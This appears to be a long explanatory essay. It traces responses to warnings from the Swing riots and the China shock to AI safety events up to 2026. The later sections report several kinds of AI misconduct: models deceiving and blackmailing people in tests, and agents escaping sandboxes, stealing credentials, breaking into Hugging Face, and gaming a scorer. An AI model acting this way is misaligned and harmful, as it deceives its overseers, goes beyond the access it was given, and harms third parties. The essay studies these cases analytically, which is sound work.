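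Ricardo changed his mind about machinery, and in 1821 he added a chapter to his main book accepting that it could hurt workers. Weavers petitioned Parliament for years to protect their wages, and in 1835 a select committee took their side, but the Commons refused to set a minimum. In 1841 a royal commission also advised against regulating wages. Opponents of a minimum had a reasonable argument. On Allen's figures, a higher legal wage would have made power looms more attractive and might have ended hand weaving sooner. That did not justify refusing weavers other kinds of help, but fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and almost no weavers could.

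### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers had a similar grievance. They earned up to half their winter income from threshing by hand, which separates grain from its husks. A horse-drawn threshing machine let one worker do the work of five. Farmers adopted the machines slowly after their invention in 1786 and faster after 1810. Riots began in Kent in August 1830, and within months labourers had burned farms and broken machines across much of southern and eastern England. They signed their threatening letters with the name of an imaginary Captain Swing. Troops put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

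The harvest had been poor and revolutions had just broken out in France and Belgium, so machines were only one possible cause of the riots. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the machines' effect. They searched newspapers for farm sales and manufacturers' advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added the machines listed in farming surveys, and matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. About 14% of parishes without a recorded machine had a riot, compared with 26% of parishes with one.

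Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict where farmers would use machines. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots, though before 1830 they had seen about as much unrest as other parishes. This method implies that each recorded machine led to about 6.4 extra riots, whereas a simple comparison of parishes gives fewer than 0.4.

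The larger figure, 6.4 riots per machine, can't be right for the whole country. Caprettini and Voth recorded about 600 machines, which at that rate would have caused more than 3,800 riots, but there were only about 3,000. The margin of error is wide enough to allow half as many riots per machine, which would be consistent with that total. The smaller figure is probably too low, because most machines never appeared in a newspaper. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had advertised one. There is good evidence that machines caused unrest, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

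The effect also depended on whether people had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, presumably because labourers could leave. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families had kept animals. These comparisons are more tentative because the soil method does not work well in the smaller groups.

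### The Reform Act of 1832

Less than two years after the first riot, Parliament passed the Reform Act, the first change in nearly two centuries to how the country elected it. The act took seats from tiny boroughs, gave them to counties and industrial cities, and let more of the middle class vote. If the riots helped the bill pass, it is the best English example of unrest over machines changing something important.

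Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, argue that the riots helped the cause of parliamentary reform. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the general elections held before and after the riots, in the summer of 1830 and the spring of 1831. The second election was in effect a referendum on reform. Each extra riot within that distance raised the share of seats won by the reforming Whigs and their allies by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier results and local conditions. Riots more than 50 kilometres away had no clear effect. The riots were also not associated with the 1830 result, which suggests that they did not simply happen in places that already leaned towards reform.

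The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which implies an effect of about 4.5 points. The reformers' share rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9% to 56.6%, so the riots would account for about a third of the rise, though Aidt and Franck say about half. Some of their other methods give effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole rise. One uses walking time by road from Sevenoaks, where the riots began, on the theory that rioting spread along the roads. In *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021) later found that news of the riots travelled through personal and trading contacts, not the transport network, which weakens the case for that method. In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh (2024) argues that the larger estimates come from ignoring how unevenly the riots affected different places,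 and rejects the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill.

Aidt and Franck also found limits to the riots' effect. Before the 1831 election, the reform bill had survived a crucial vote in the Commons by 302 to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, they conclude that petitions, peaceful meetings, self-interest and, to a lesser degree, violence in the cities swayed members in that vote, but rural riots did not. The Swing riots probably won the reformers some seats in 1831, but they were one influence among several.

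The labourers got very little from the Reform Act. It roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population, but did not include farm labourers, and in 1834 the new Parliament made poor relief harsher. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, see the act as part of a plan to limit the Crown's power so that Parliament would trust the state with stronger means of repression, and note that heavy spending on police followed almost immediately. On either account, the people in power were responding to the danger of revolt, not to the loss of winter work.

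Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), credit the rioters with more success. They thought this was the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because many farmers did not bring the threshing machines back on the old scale for years. If so, the labourers got some of what they wanted directly from frightened employers while Parliament was dealing with other matters.

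### How economists measured the China shock

American imports from China grew quickly in the 1990s and faster still after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. American manufacturing employed about 17 million people in 2000 and fewer than 12 million in 2010. Other changes, including automation and a deep recession, happened in the same decade, so the national totals can't show how much of the loss came from trade.

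David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared places instead, in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where most people both live and work. Each zone's exposure depended on which industries it had at the start:

exposure = sum over industries of (zone's share of the industry's national workforce × growth in imports from China) ÷ all workers in the zone.

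Suppose a zone has 10% of the country's furniture workers and 50,000 workers in total. If furniture imports from China grow by $1 billion, the formula assigns the zone $100 million, or $2,000 per worker. A nearby zone full of hospitals would get almost nothing. American demand could also raise imports, so the three economists used China's sales to eight other rich countries to pick out the part of the growth that came from China's rising productivity.

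An extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points, and so by about 1.2 points in the furniture town. From 1990 to 2007 this came to about 1.5 million jobs, a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) added the effects on suppliers and local businesses and estimated that the country lost 2 million to 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011.

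Comparing places shows how much worse one did than another, but it misses anything that helped everyone, such as cheaper goods. The damage also varied by place. In *The China Shock Revisited*, Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) found that companies in well-educated cities replaced many of the factory jobs with service jobs, while much of the Midwest and South saw little of this. People who think the China shock is exaggerated can fairly point to those cities, but their objection doesn't hold for laid-off workers in furniture towns.

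The losses lasted much longer than economists had expected. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that import competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but the hardest-hit places still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn and colleagues followed individual workers and found that the total number of jobs in these places recovered after 2010, mostly because younger people and newcomers took low-paid work in services. Few of the original factory workers recovered, and they became less likely to move away. Most hand-loom weavers had also stayed where they were.

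### Small help and late tariffs

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme dating from 1962, pays for retraining and extends benefits for people who lose jobs to imports. *The China Syndrome* found that for each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per person. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for only 23 cents of that, far less than the roughly $8 rise in disability benefits, which go to people who might never work again.

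The United States imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods in July 2018, more than 16 years after China joined the World Trade Organization and about eight years after the shock had levelled off. President Obama had put a tariff on Chinese goods in 2009, but only on tyres and only for three years. The 2018 tariffs were binding, costly and aimed at the imports that had done the damage, so they have a better claim to count as heeding the warning than anything Parliament did for the weavers. But *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2024) found that they did not raise employment in the industries they protected, and that China's retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming. Voters in protected areas still moved towards the Republicans, possibly because they appreciated the attempt.

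The losses had already affected elections. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that mostly white areas with heavy exposure became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed areas with non-white majorities tended to elect more liberal Democrats. The same economists estimated in a separate note that if Chinese imports had grown half as fast, Donald Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016. He won each by less than one percentage point, so many other factors could also have changed the result.

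### Who gets the blame

Modern workers seem more inclined to blame foreigners than machines, unlike the Luddites and the Swing rioters. Nicole Wu's *Misattributed Blame?* (2022) compared people in jobs that machines could easily take over with people in safer jobs, using a large national survey from the 2016 American election. Those at greater risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after Wu controlled for the usual explanations of such views. The blame is an inference, because respondents were not asked who had taken anyone's job. Some of these workers may also have been right, because routine factory work is exposed to imports as well as to robots.

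An experiment avoids part of that problem. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik asked Americans to read about a factory closing and varied the reason. Support for limits on imports rose when the factory was moving abroad, especially to a poor country. It also rose when the reason was new technology, even though import limits would do nothing to stop that. Bad management was the only reason that did not increase support.

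Correcting people's beliefs about automation may do little to change the policies they support. In three survey experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang gave American workers information about the jobs that machines had replaced and would probably replace in future. The information convinced them that automation threatened jobs, but it barely changed their views on welfare, trade and immigration, and it did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for the change.

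Zhang's result is evidence that better information alone would not redirect the anger. It doesn't prove that real automation would leave politics unchanged, because reading a few paragraphs in a survey affects people much less than losing a job, and many people take their views on trade and immigration from their party. All three studies came before most people had used a chatbot, and attitudes to AI may be different.

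Perhaps machines are harder to blame when people encounter them only indirectly. A stocking-maker in 1811 knew which workshop had the new frames. A factory that automates today may just stop hiring for ten years while its customers get cheaper goods. A foreign competitor is easier to picture, and some politicians usually offer to act against it.

### When the response is fast

In these cases the losses built up over many years and fell on a few trades and regions, while everyone else got cheaper cloth, bread or furniture. No single moment in the weavers' long decline forced Parliament to act. Politicians did respond to the frame-breaking, the Swing riots and the 2016 election, which were sudden.

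The Reform Act counts partly against this pattern, because it came quickly and lasted, though it mainly helped other people. The US response to the pandemic in the spring of 2020 is a clearer counterexample. When workplaces closed, 3.3 million Americans claimed unemployment benefit in a single week. President Trump signed the CARES Act on March 27, the day after that figure came out, and it added $600 a week to every unemployed person's benefit. The losses hit every state and both parties' voters at once. But Congress expected them to be temporary and didn't have to decide whether to restrict a profitable technology, so the speed of that response may be a poor guide to how governments would handle permanent losses from automation.

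## AI dangers shown without harm, from laboratory tests to Claude Mythos Preview

Job losses build up over years, but AI researchers have tried to give earlier warnings through harmless demonstrations, often in simulations. Tests in 2023 and 2025 showed AI models deceiving and blackmailing people, but critics said the scenarios were contrived. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a model it considered too good at breaking into software to release to the public. Governments and companies took that demonstration far more seriously than the earlier tests.

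### An insider trade and a blackmail threat

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit for political leaders and experts. Members of its Frontier AI Taskforce showed them a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, already publicly available, played a trader at a fictional investment company. Its supposed colleagues told it that the company was struggling and gave it a merger tip that it acknowledged it should not use.

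Hogg (2023) recounts in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* that the model first turned the trade down as too risky. A user then reminded it that the merger news was only hours away, mentioned an industry downturn that could ruin the company, and added "We're all counting on you". The model made the trade, gave its manager a false explanation, and lied again when she asked directly.

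Apollo reported that the model did this consistently in repeated tests. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the BBC that his team had needed to look for a scenario that produced the behaviour, and that he found this "a little bit soothing". He described the deception as more an accident than a plot and doubted that it had surprised OpenAI. But he worried because he thought models whose deception would matter were not far off.

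Anthropic published a larger experiment in June 2025, on what it called agentic misalignment. It placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company with access to the internal emails. The model learned from them that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It could accept being replaced or threaten to expose him, and the scenario left it few other options. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in scenarios of this kind. Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme version, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived".

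Apollo showed its test to politicians. Anthropic's study was mainly for other researchers, although newspapers covered it widely. Its lead author, Aengus Lynch, wrote that he wanted to alert the field before the behaviour appeared in real use.

### Whether a contrived test is evidence

Lynch tried hundreds of prompts before Claude blackmailed anyone, according to his own account in the forum discussion *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* The 96% rate therefore comes from a scenario that the researchers kept because it produced blackmail. It does not show how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

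*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI scheming more broadly, comparing it with earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language. It urges researchers to rely less on anecdotes, add proper control conditions, and stop attributing human motives to models without good grounds. It does not rule out that models scheme. The blackmail study seems to have had better controls than the criticism implies, since Lynch reported that either a conflict of goals or a threat of replacement alone was enough to produce the misbehaviour.

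There are some good replies to the charge of contrivance. The prompts that Lynch had tuned on Claude also worked on other companies' models, so the behaviour was not a quirk of one system. Rare situations also come up often if enough agents are at work. Suppose one agent session in a million happens to contain both a serious conflict and a way to do harm, and that models misbehave in 80% of those. With 10 million sessions a day, that makes

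10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.8 = 8 incidents a day.

The number of sessions and the one-in-a-million figure are both invented, and 80% is surely too high for situations that nobody designed to provoke a model. At 1%, there would be one incident every ten days. We can't tell from the test which percentage is closer, but it does show that the rate isn't zero.

Other critics said the models were only playing a role. Anthropic has since partly agreed. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company attributed the blackmail mainly to training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. An agent with access to your email can still do the same damage, whether it wants to survive or is imitating a villain who does.

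Later events supported part of the warning. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions. The agent submitted a change to matplotlib, an open-source programming library. After a maintainer rejected the change, it published a personal attack on him to force him to reconsider. In July 2026, agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into a real company, Hugging Face. Both cases support the general claim that agents sometimes harm people who get in the way of their goals. Neither involved a model blackmailing someone to avoid being replaced, which was the result that made headlines.

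Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Lynch and colleagues still found new failures in other simulations, including agents that secretly altered a project they objected to. They caution that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a falling rate of blackmail could mean either that newer models are safer or that they recognise the scenario.

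### The Lemoine effect

MIRI thinks the world responded to such results with "a collective shrug". One reason it gives in *If Anyone Builds It* is that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves, so experts will never agree on what a single observation means. Another is that harm does not grow in proportion to an AI's ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

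*The Lemoine Effect*, from MIRI's If Anyone Builds It, describes how a premature alarm can make people dismiss later ones. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, and everyone else correctly dismisses it because the technology is still weak. When the technology improves, the alarm is hard to raise again because people have learned that only cranks worry about it. A machine's claim to have feelings is a turning point in science fiction, but hardly anyone minded when Anthropic and OpenAI instructed their models to treat the matter as an open question. MIRI doubts that those models were conscious, but it thinks the episode shows how a society gets used to crossing a line.

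MIRI's further claim that the world "has done nothing" about these signs goes too far. Anthropic retrained its models and offered an explanation of what had gone wrong, though "science fiction in the training data" is much vaguer than NASA's finding of a worn wire. The Lemoine effect is also hard to test, because it is hard to tell whether people are right to ignore a repeated alarm or have wrongly stopped paying attention to it. But the effect does imply that people will pay less attention to a warning they have heard many times. Security experts had predicted for years that AI would transform hacking, so the reaction to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 is evidence against the effect, at least for dangers of that kind.

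### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time (a "frontier model"), on April 7, 2026. The company had not trained it specifically for hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that such models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let attackers in. Within a few weeks, Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

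To attack software, a hacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, compared Mythos with Anthropic's previous best model on flaws in the Firefox browser. The older model had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, wrote that the model's skill at developing exploits, especially its ability to assemble a complete attack, concerned them most and was a main reason for restricting it.

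Anthropic expected other developers, some of which might be less careful, to reach the same level soon, so it first gave the model to organisations that could repair important software. Its 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released such models.

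Outsiders could not check most of the claims at first, because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this and, as a partial solution, published hashes for some of the flaws. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document and that nobody can turn back into the text. When Anthropic releases the documents, anyone can recalculate the codes and confirm that the company had the evidence in April. Anthropic also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of cases.

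### The independent test

The British taskforce that had presented the insider trading test was by now the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. One of its trials of Mythos simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to complete control, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

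An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten works is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

That assumes nobody notices the failures, and nobody could in the simulation because it had no defenders. The model was also not penalized for setting off alarms, and the institute had already given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once it had access, but the institute could not say whether well-defended companies were at risk.

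In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the same 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Luck could explain the improvement over the original's 3 in 10, because with so few attempts, 3 successes are consistent with a true success rate between about 11% and 60%, and 6 with one between about 31% and 83%. But in 3 of 10 attempts the newer version also completed a second simulation, involving industrial control systems, that no model had finished before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the original Mythos.

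### Marketing, or a real advance

Anthropic had an interest in publicising how powerful its product was, and it planned to charge the partners once their free use ran out. Sceptics said Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos on many tests and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe. Mohammad Ahmad, whose article West Virginia University (2026) publicised, accepted that Mythos was a threat but denied that it fundamentally changed the situation. The software developer Simon Willison disagreed with the sceptics, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* on the day of the announcement that restricting the model "sounds necessary to me" (Willison, 2026).

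The fullest assessment of the evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. Part of the disagreement arose because some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos that was no better than GPT-5.5.

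Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was a big advance in finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations together reported about 2.4 times as many serious vulnerabilities in April as in a typical month of 2025, and 3.6 times as many in May. But they were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In curl, one of the most thoroughly checked programs, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the tools they had already used.

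Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said Mythos and similar models had done a year's testing in under three weeks. Most of these companies were Anthropic's partners and had some reason to praise the model, but their engineers would also have had to deal with its false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities "aren't just 'hype'", and the sceptics seem to have been right mainly about finding flaws, not about exploiting them.

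### What the June executive order requires

Anthropic had been talking to American officials about Mythos since before the announcement. President Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21, but called off the signing because he didn't want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a revised order on June 2. The original draft asked developers to give the government access to their models up to 90 days before release, according to Politico's reporting in SiliconANGLE (2026), and the final version cut this to 30.

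The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives officials 60 days to design a secret test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily ask for that assessment, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licences or permits for new models.

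PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) described the government's access as lasting up to a month before public release. The order is slightly stricter because the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. Under that arrangement, officials would have seen Mythos before Apple or JPMorganChase did.

The order does bind federal agencies. Within 30 days, CISA had to issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian government systems. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials share newly found flaws and coordinate repairs, though companies can choose whether to take part. Agencies must also help small operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get defensive tools. For AI developers, the order is like the advisory that power companies received after the Aurora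 generator test, but with even less pressure to comply.

It is harder to establish whether Mythos prompted the order, because the order mentions neither the model nor Anthropic and refers only to "new national security considerations". The circumstantial evidence that it did is fairly good. Trump signed the order exactly eight weeks after the announcement, it defines a covered model purely by hacking ability, and its trusted partners closely resemble Anthropic's. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, called the order a marked change from a largely hands-off approach. A legal analysis on Mondaq attributes the order to the arrival of capable frontier models in general. Those included GPT-5.5 by then, so Mythos was probably the largest single influence but not the only one.

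### Why people took this one seriously

Researchers at Apollo and Anthropic had earlier tried to show what a model tends to do, which depends on how one interprets its behaviour, whereas Mythos showed what a model can do. A flaw in OpenBSD that crashes the computer will do so whether or not the model was playing a role when it found it. The software's maintainers could check the flaw themselves, and they confirmed it was real by issuing a patch. The sceptic Ben, who thought that a staged escape would look the same whether or not the danger was real, would find it hard to say that about a patch.

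The outside test made the company more believable too, particularly because the institute was frank about the test's limits. But officials had also presented the 2023 demonstration, so government involvement alone can't explain the difference. A third reason to believe Anthropic was its decision to forgo public sales, which meant giving up revenue rather than just calling its product dangerous. It's unclear how much this cost the company. The $100 million was the price of using Anthropic's own computers, which probably cost it less to provide, and the announcement was excellent publicity.

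Self-interest probably also mattered. The companies that responded owned the flawed software and knew what to do about flaws, whereas the blackmail experiment revealed nothing that a bank or software maker could repair. Because all these differences occurred together, nobody can say which mattered most. They also limit what the demonstration proved, since someone convinced by Mythos that AI hacking is dangerous has learned little about whether models will deceive or disobey their users.

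### A head start for defenders

Organisations responded mostly by rushing to use the model for defence. Software makers searched their code and patched it, and the British institute advised organisations to install updates and control access properly. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Evaluation*, Anthropic also planned to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors threats to the financial system. Few of those involved proposed to stop building such models. Anthropic argued that the models' hacking ability was another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI.

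Anthropic held the model back only to gain time, and said from the start that it hoped to offer similar models widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous output. Nine weeks later it released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking. On October 6 it expanded a programme through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1.

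The head start was short. Anthropic allowed up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, so the details of a flaw reported on April 7 could stay unpublished until August 20. By May, GPT-5.5 had already matched the original Mythos on the 32-step attack.

Software makers heeded the warning, Anthropic did so for a while, and the US government set binding rules only for its own agencies. Patching was a sensible answer to the danger that Mythos had revealed, because the flaws were already in the software and withholding one model would not have removed them. People who want to halt AI development would still call this the wrong response, because it increased demand for the technology. Patching also did nothing about agents that misbehave. In July, according to the Financial Express, OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in both OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face's, although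 nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

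## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, and OpenAI did not realise what they had done until July 20. Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a model could break into software when somebody asked it to. OpenAI's agents picked their target themselves, and this was closer to the loss of control that Carlsmith and others had warned about.

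### How the agents got out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, accounted for roughly 5% of it, according to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of an outside investigation.

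The trouble had started in May, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run couldn't reach a file it needed. It left a note on an internal server that supplied software to all the agents, asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and at about that time a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alarm led staff to more of the same activity, but the people on call advised there was no need to stop the test.

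A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed testing on July 7. The managers who handled the crash did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

The next day an agent stuck on an impossible task found a new way to leave messages and asked for help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later sent two researchers to OpenAI's offices with a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the message board by July 13 and more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others deliberately risked failing their own tests to get information for the group.

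On July 10 an agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face credentials that users had left public, and posted them on the board. The next day agents got Hugging Face's servers to run their commands, and about 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 servers and went from one of them to administrator-level access in several parts of the system in less than 13 hours. They also copied four private code repositories and some private data, and used accounts or software belonging to customers of two other companies.

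Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and announced three days later that an AI agent had attacked it. By the time OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, agents had also taken over one of its research clusters. When the two companies compared evidence on July 20, they found the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and nobody was hurt. But one of its teams had first seen agents using the message board about eight weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. Babcock & Wilcox had likewise failed to act on its engineer's memo about Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident.

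### What the agents wanted

The agents were trying to get a passing score, and many of them had correctly concluded that their tasks were impossible. Within four hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how ExploitGym generates its answers, so that any agent could produce the right one without hacking anything. But they had read the research paper behind the test, and believed that the scoring software would also check whether they had got the answer honestly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Stealing answers seems to have been a lesser motive.

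OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have handed in their answers on the first night and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that they did all of this without improving their scores. It also reports that no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Removing impossible tasks from the test would help, though ordinary work includes impossible tasks too.

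Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the time took part in the attack. Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal of finding a solution. The agents seemed interested in deceiving the scorer, but rarely people. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

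This is good evidence for a fairly old worry, that a system with a dull goal may do harmful things because they are useful for reaching it. It isn't evidence that the agents hated anyone or wanted to survive. A sceptic could object that OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, lowered its safeguards, set it a hacking test and made some of the questions impossible, which made the setup about as provocative as the blackmail experiment. That is some reason not to use the event to judge how often agents will behave this way in normal use. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss the event, because Hugging Face's servers were real and the company had not agreed to take part in a test.

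The evidence on motive is better than the evidence on how OpenAI managed the risk. Wijk and colleagues read messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they said they had disclosed any removals by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. But OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions, which did not cover its safeguards, its own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admitted that some of their wording reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

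### Near misses and deliberate attacks

The break-in did some damage but was much closer to a near miss than to a disaster. Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The true number is probably higher, since companies may never report many incidents.

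Deliberate misuse is a different problem, because the agents are following someone's instructions. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Claude did most of the work, with people stepping in to make a handful of decisions. In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system directed an attacker towards the network that runs a water utility's equipment and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

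As of early December 2026, no AI system was publicly known to have caused or enabled a single disaster that killed large numbers of people. People who want to act on warnings have had to rely on less serious incidents, such as the theft of code and a break-in that did not interrupt a water supply.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI made the most concrete changes. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also delayed some of its most advanced training runs, isolated its tests more strictly, and devoted more computing power to monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of trouble. These changes cost money and addressed the danger, so OpenAI heeded the warning to some extent. But no law required the changes, the company can reverse them, and the outside investigators had no mandate to judge whether they would work.

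OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If they do, a repair at one company reduces the danger only until a less careful developer, or a criminal with a downloaded model, can cause similar break-ins.

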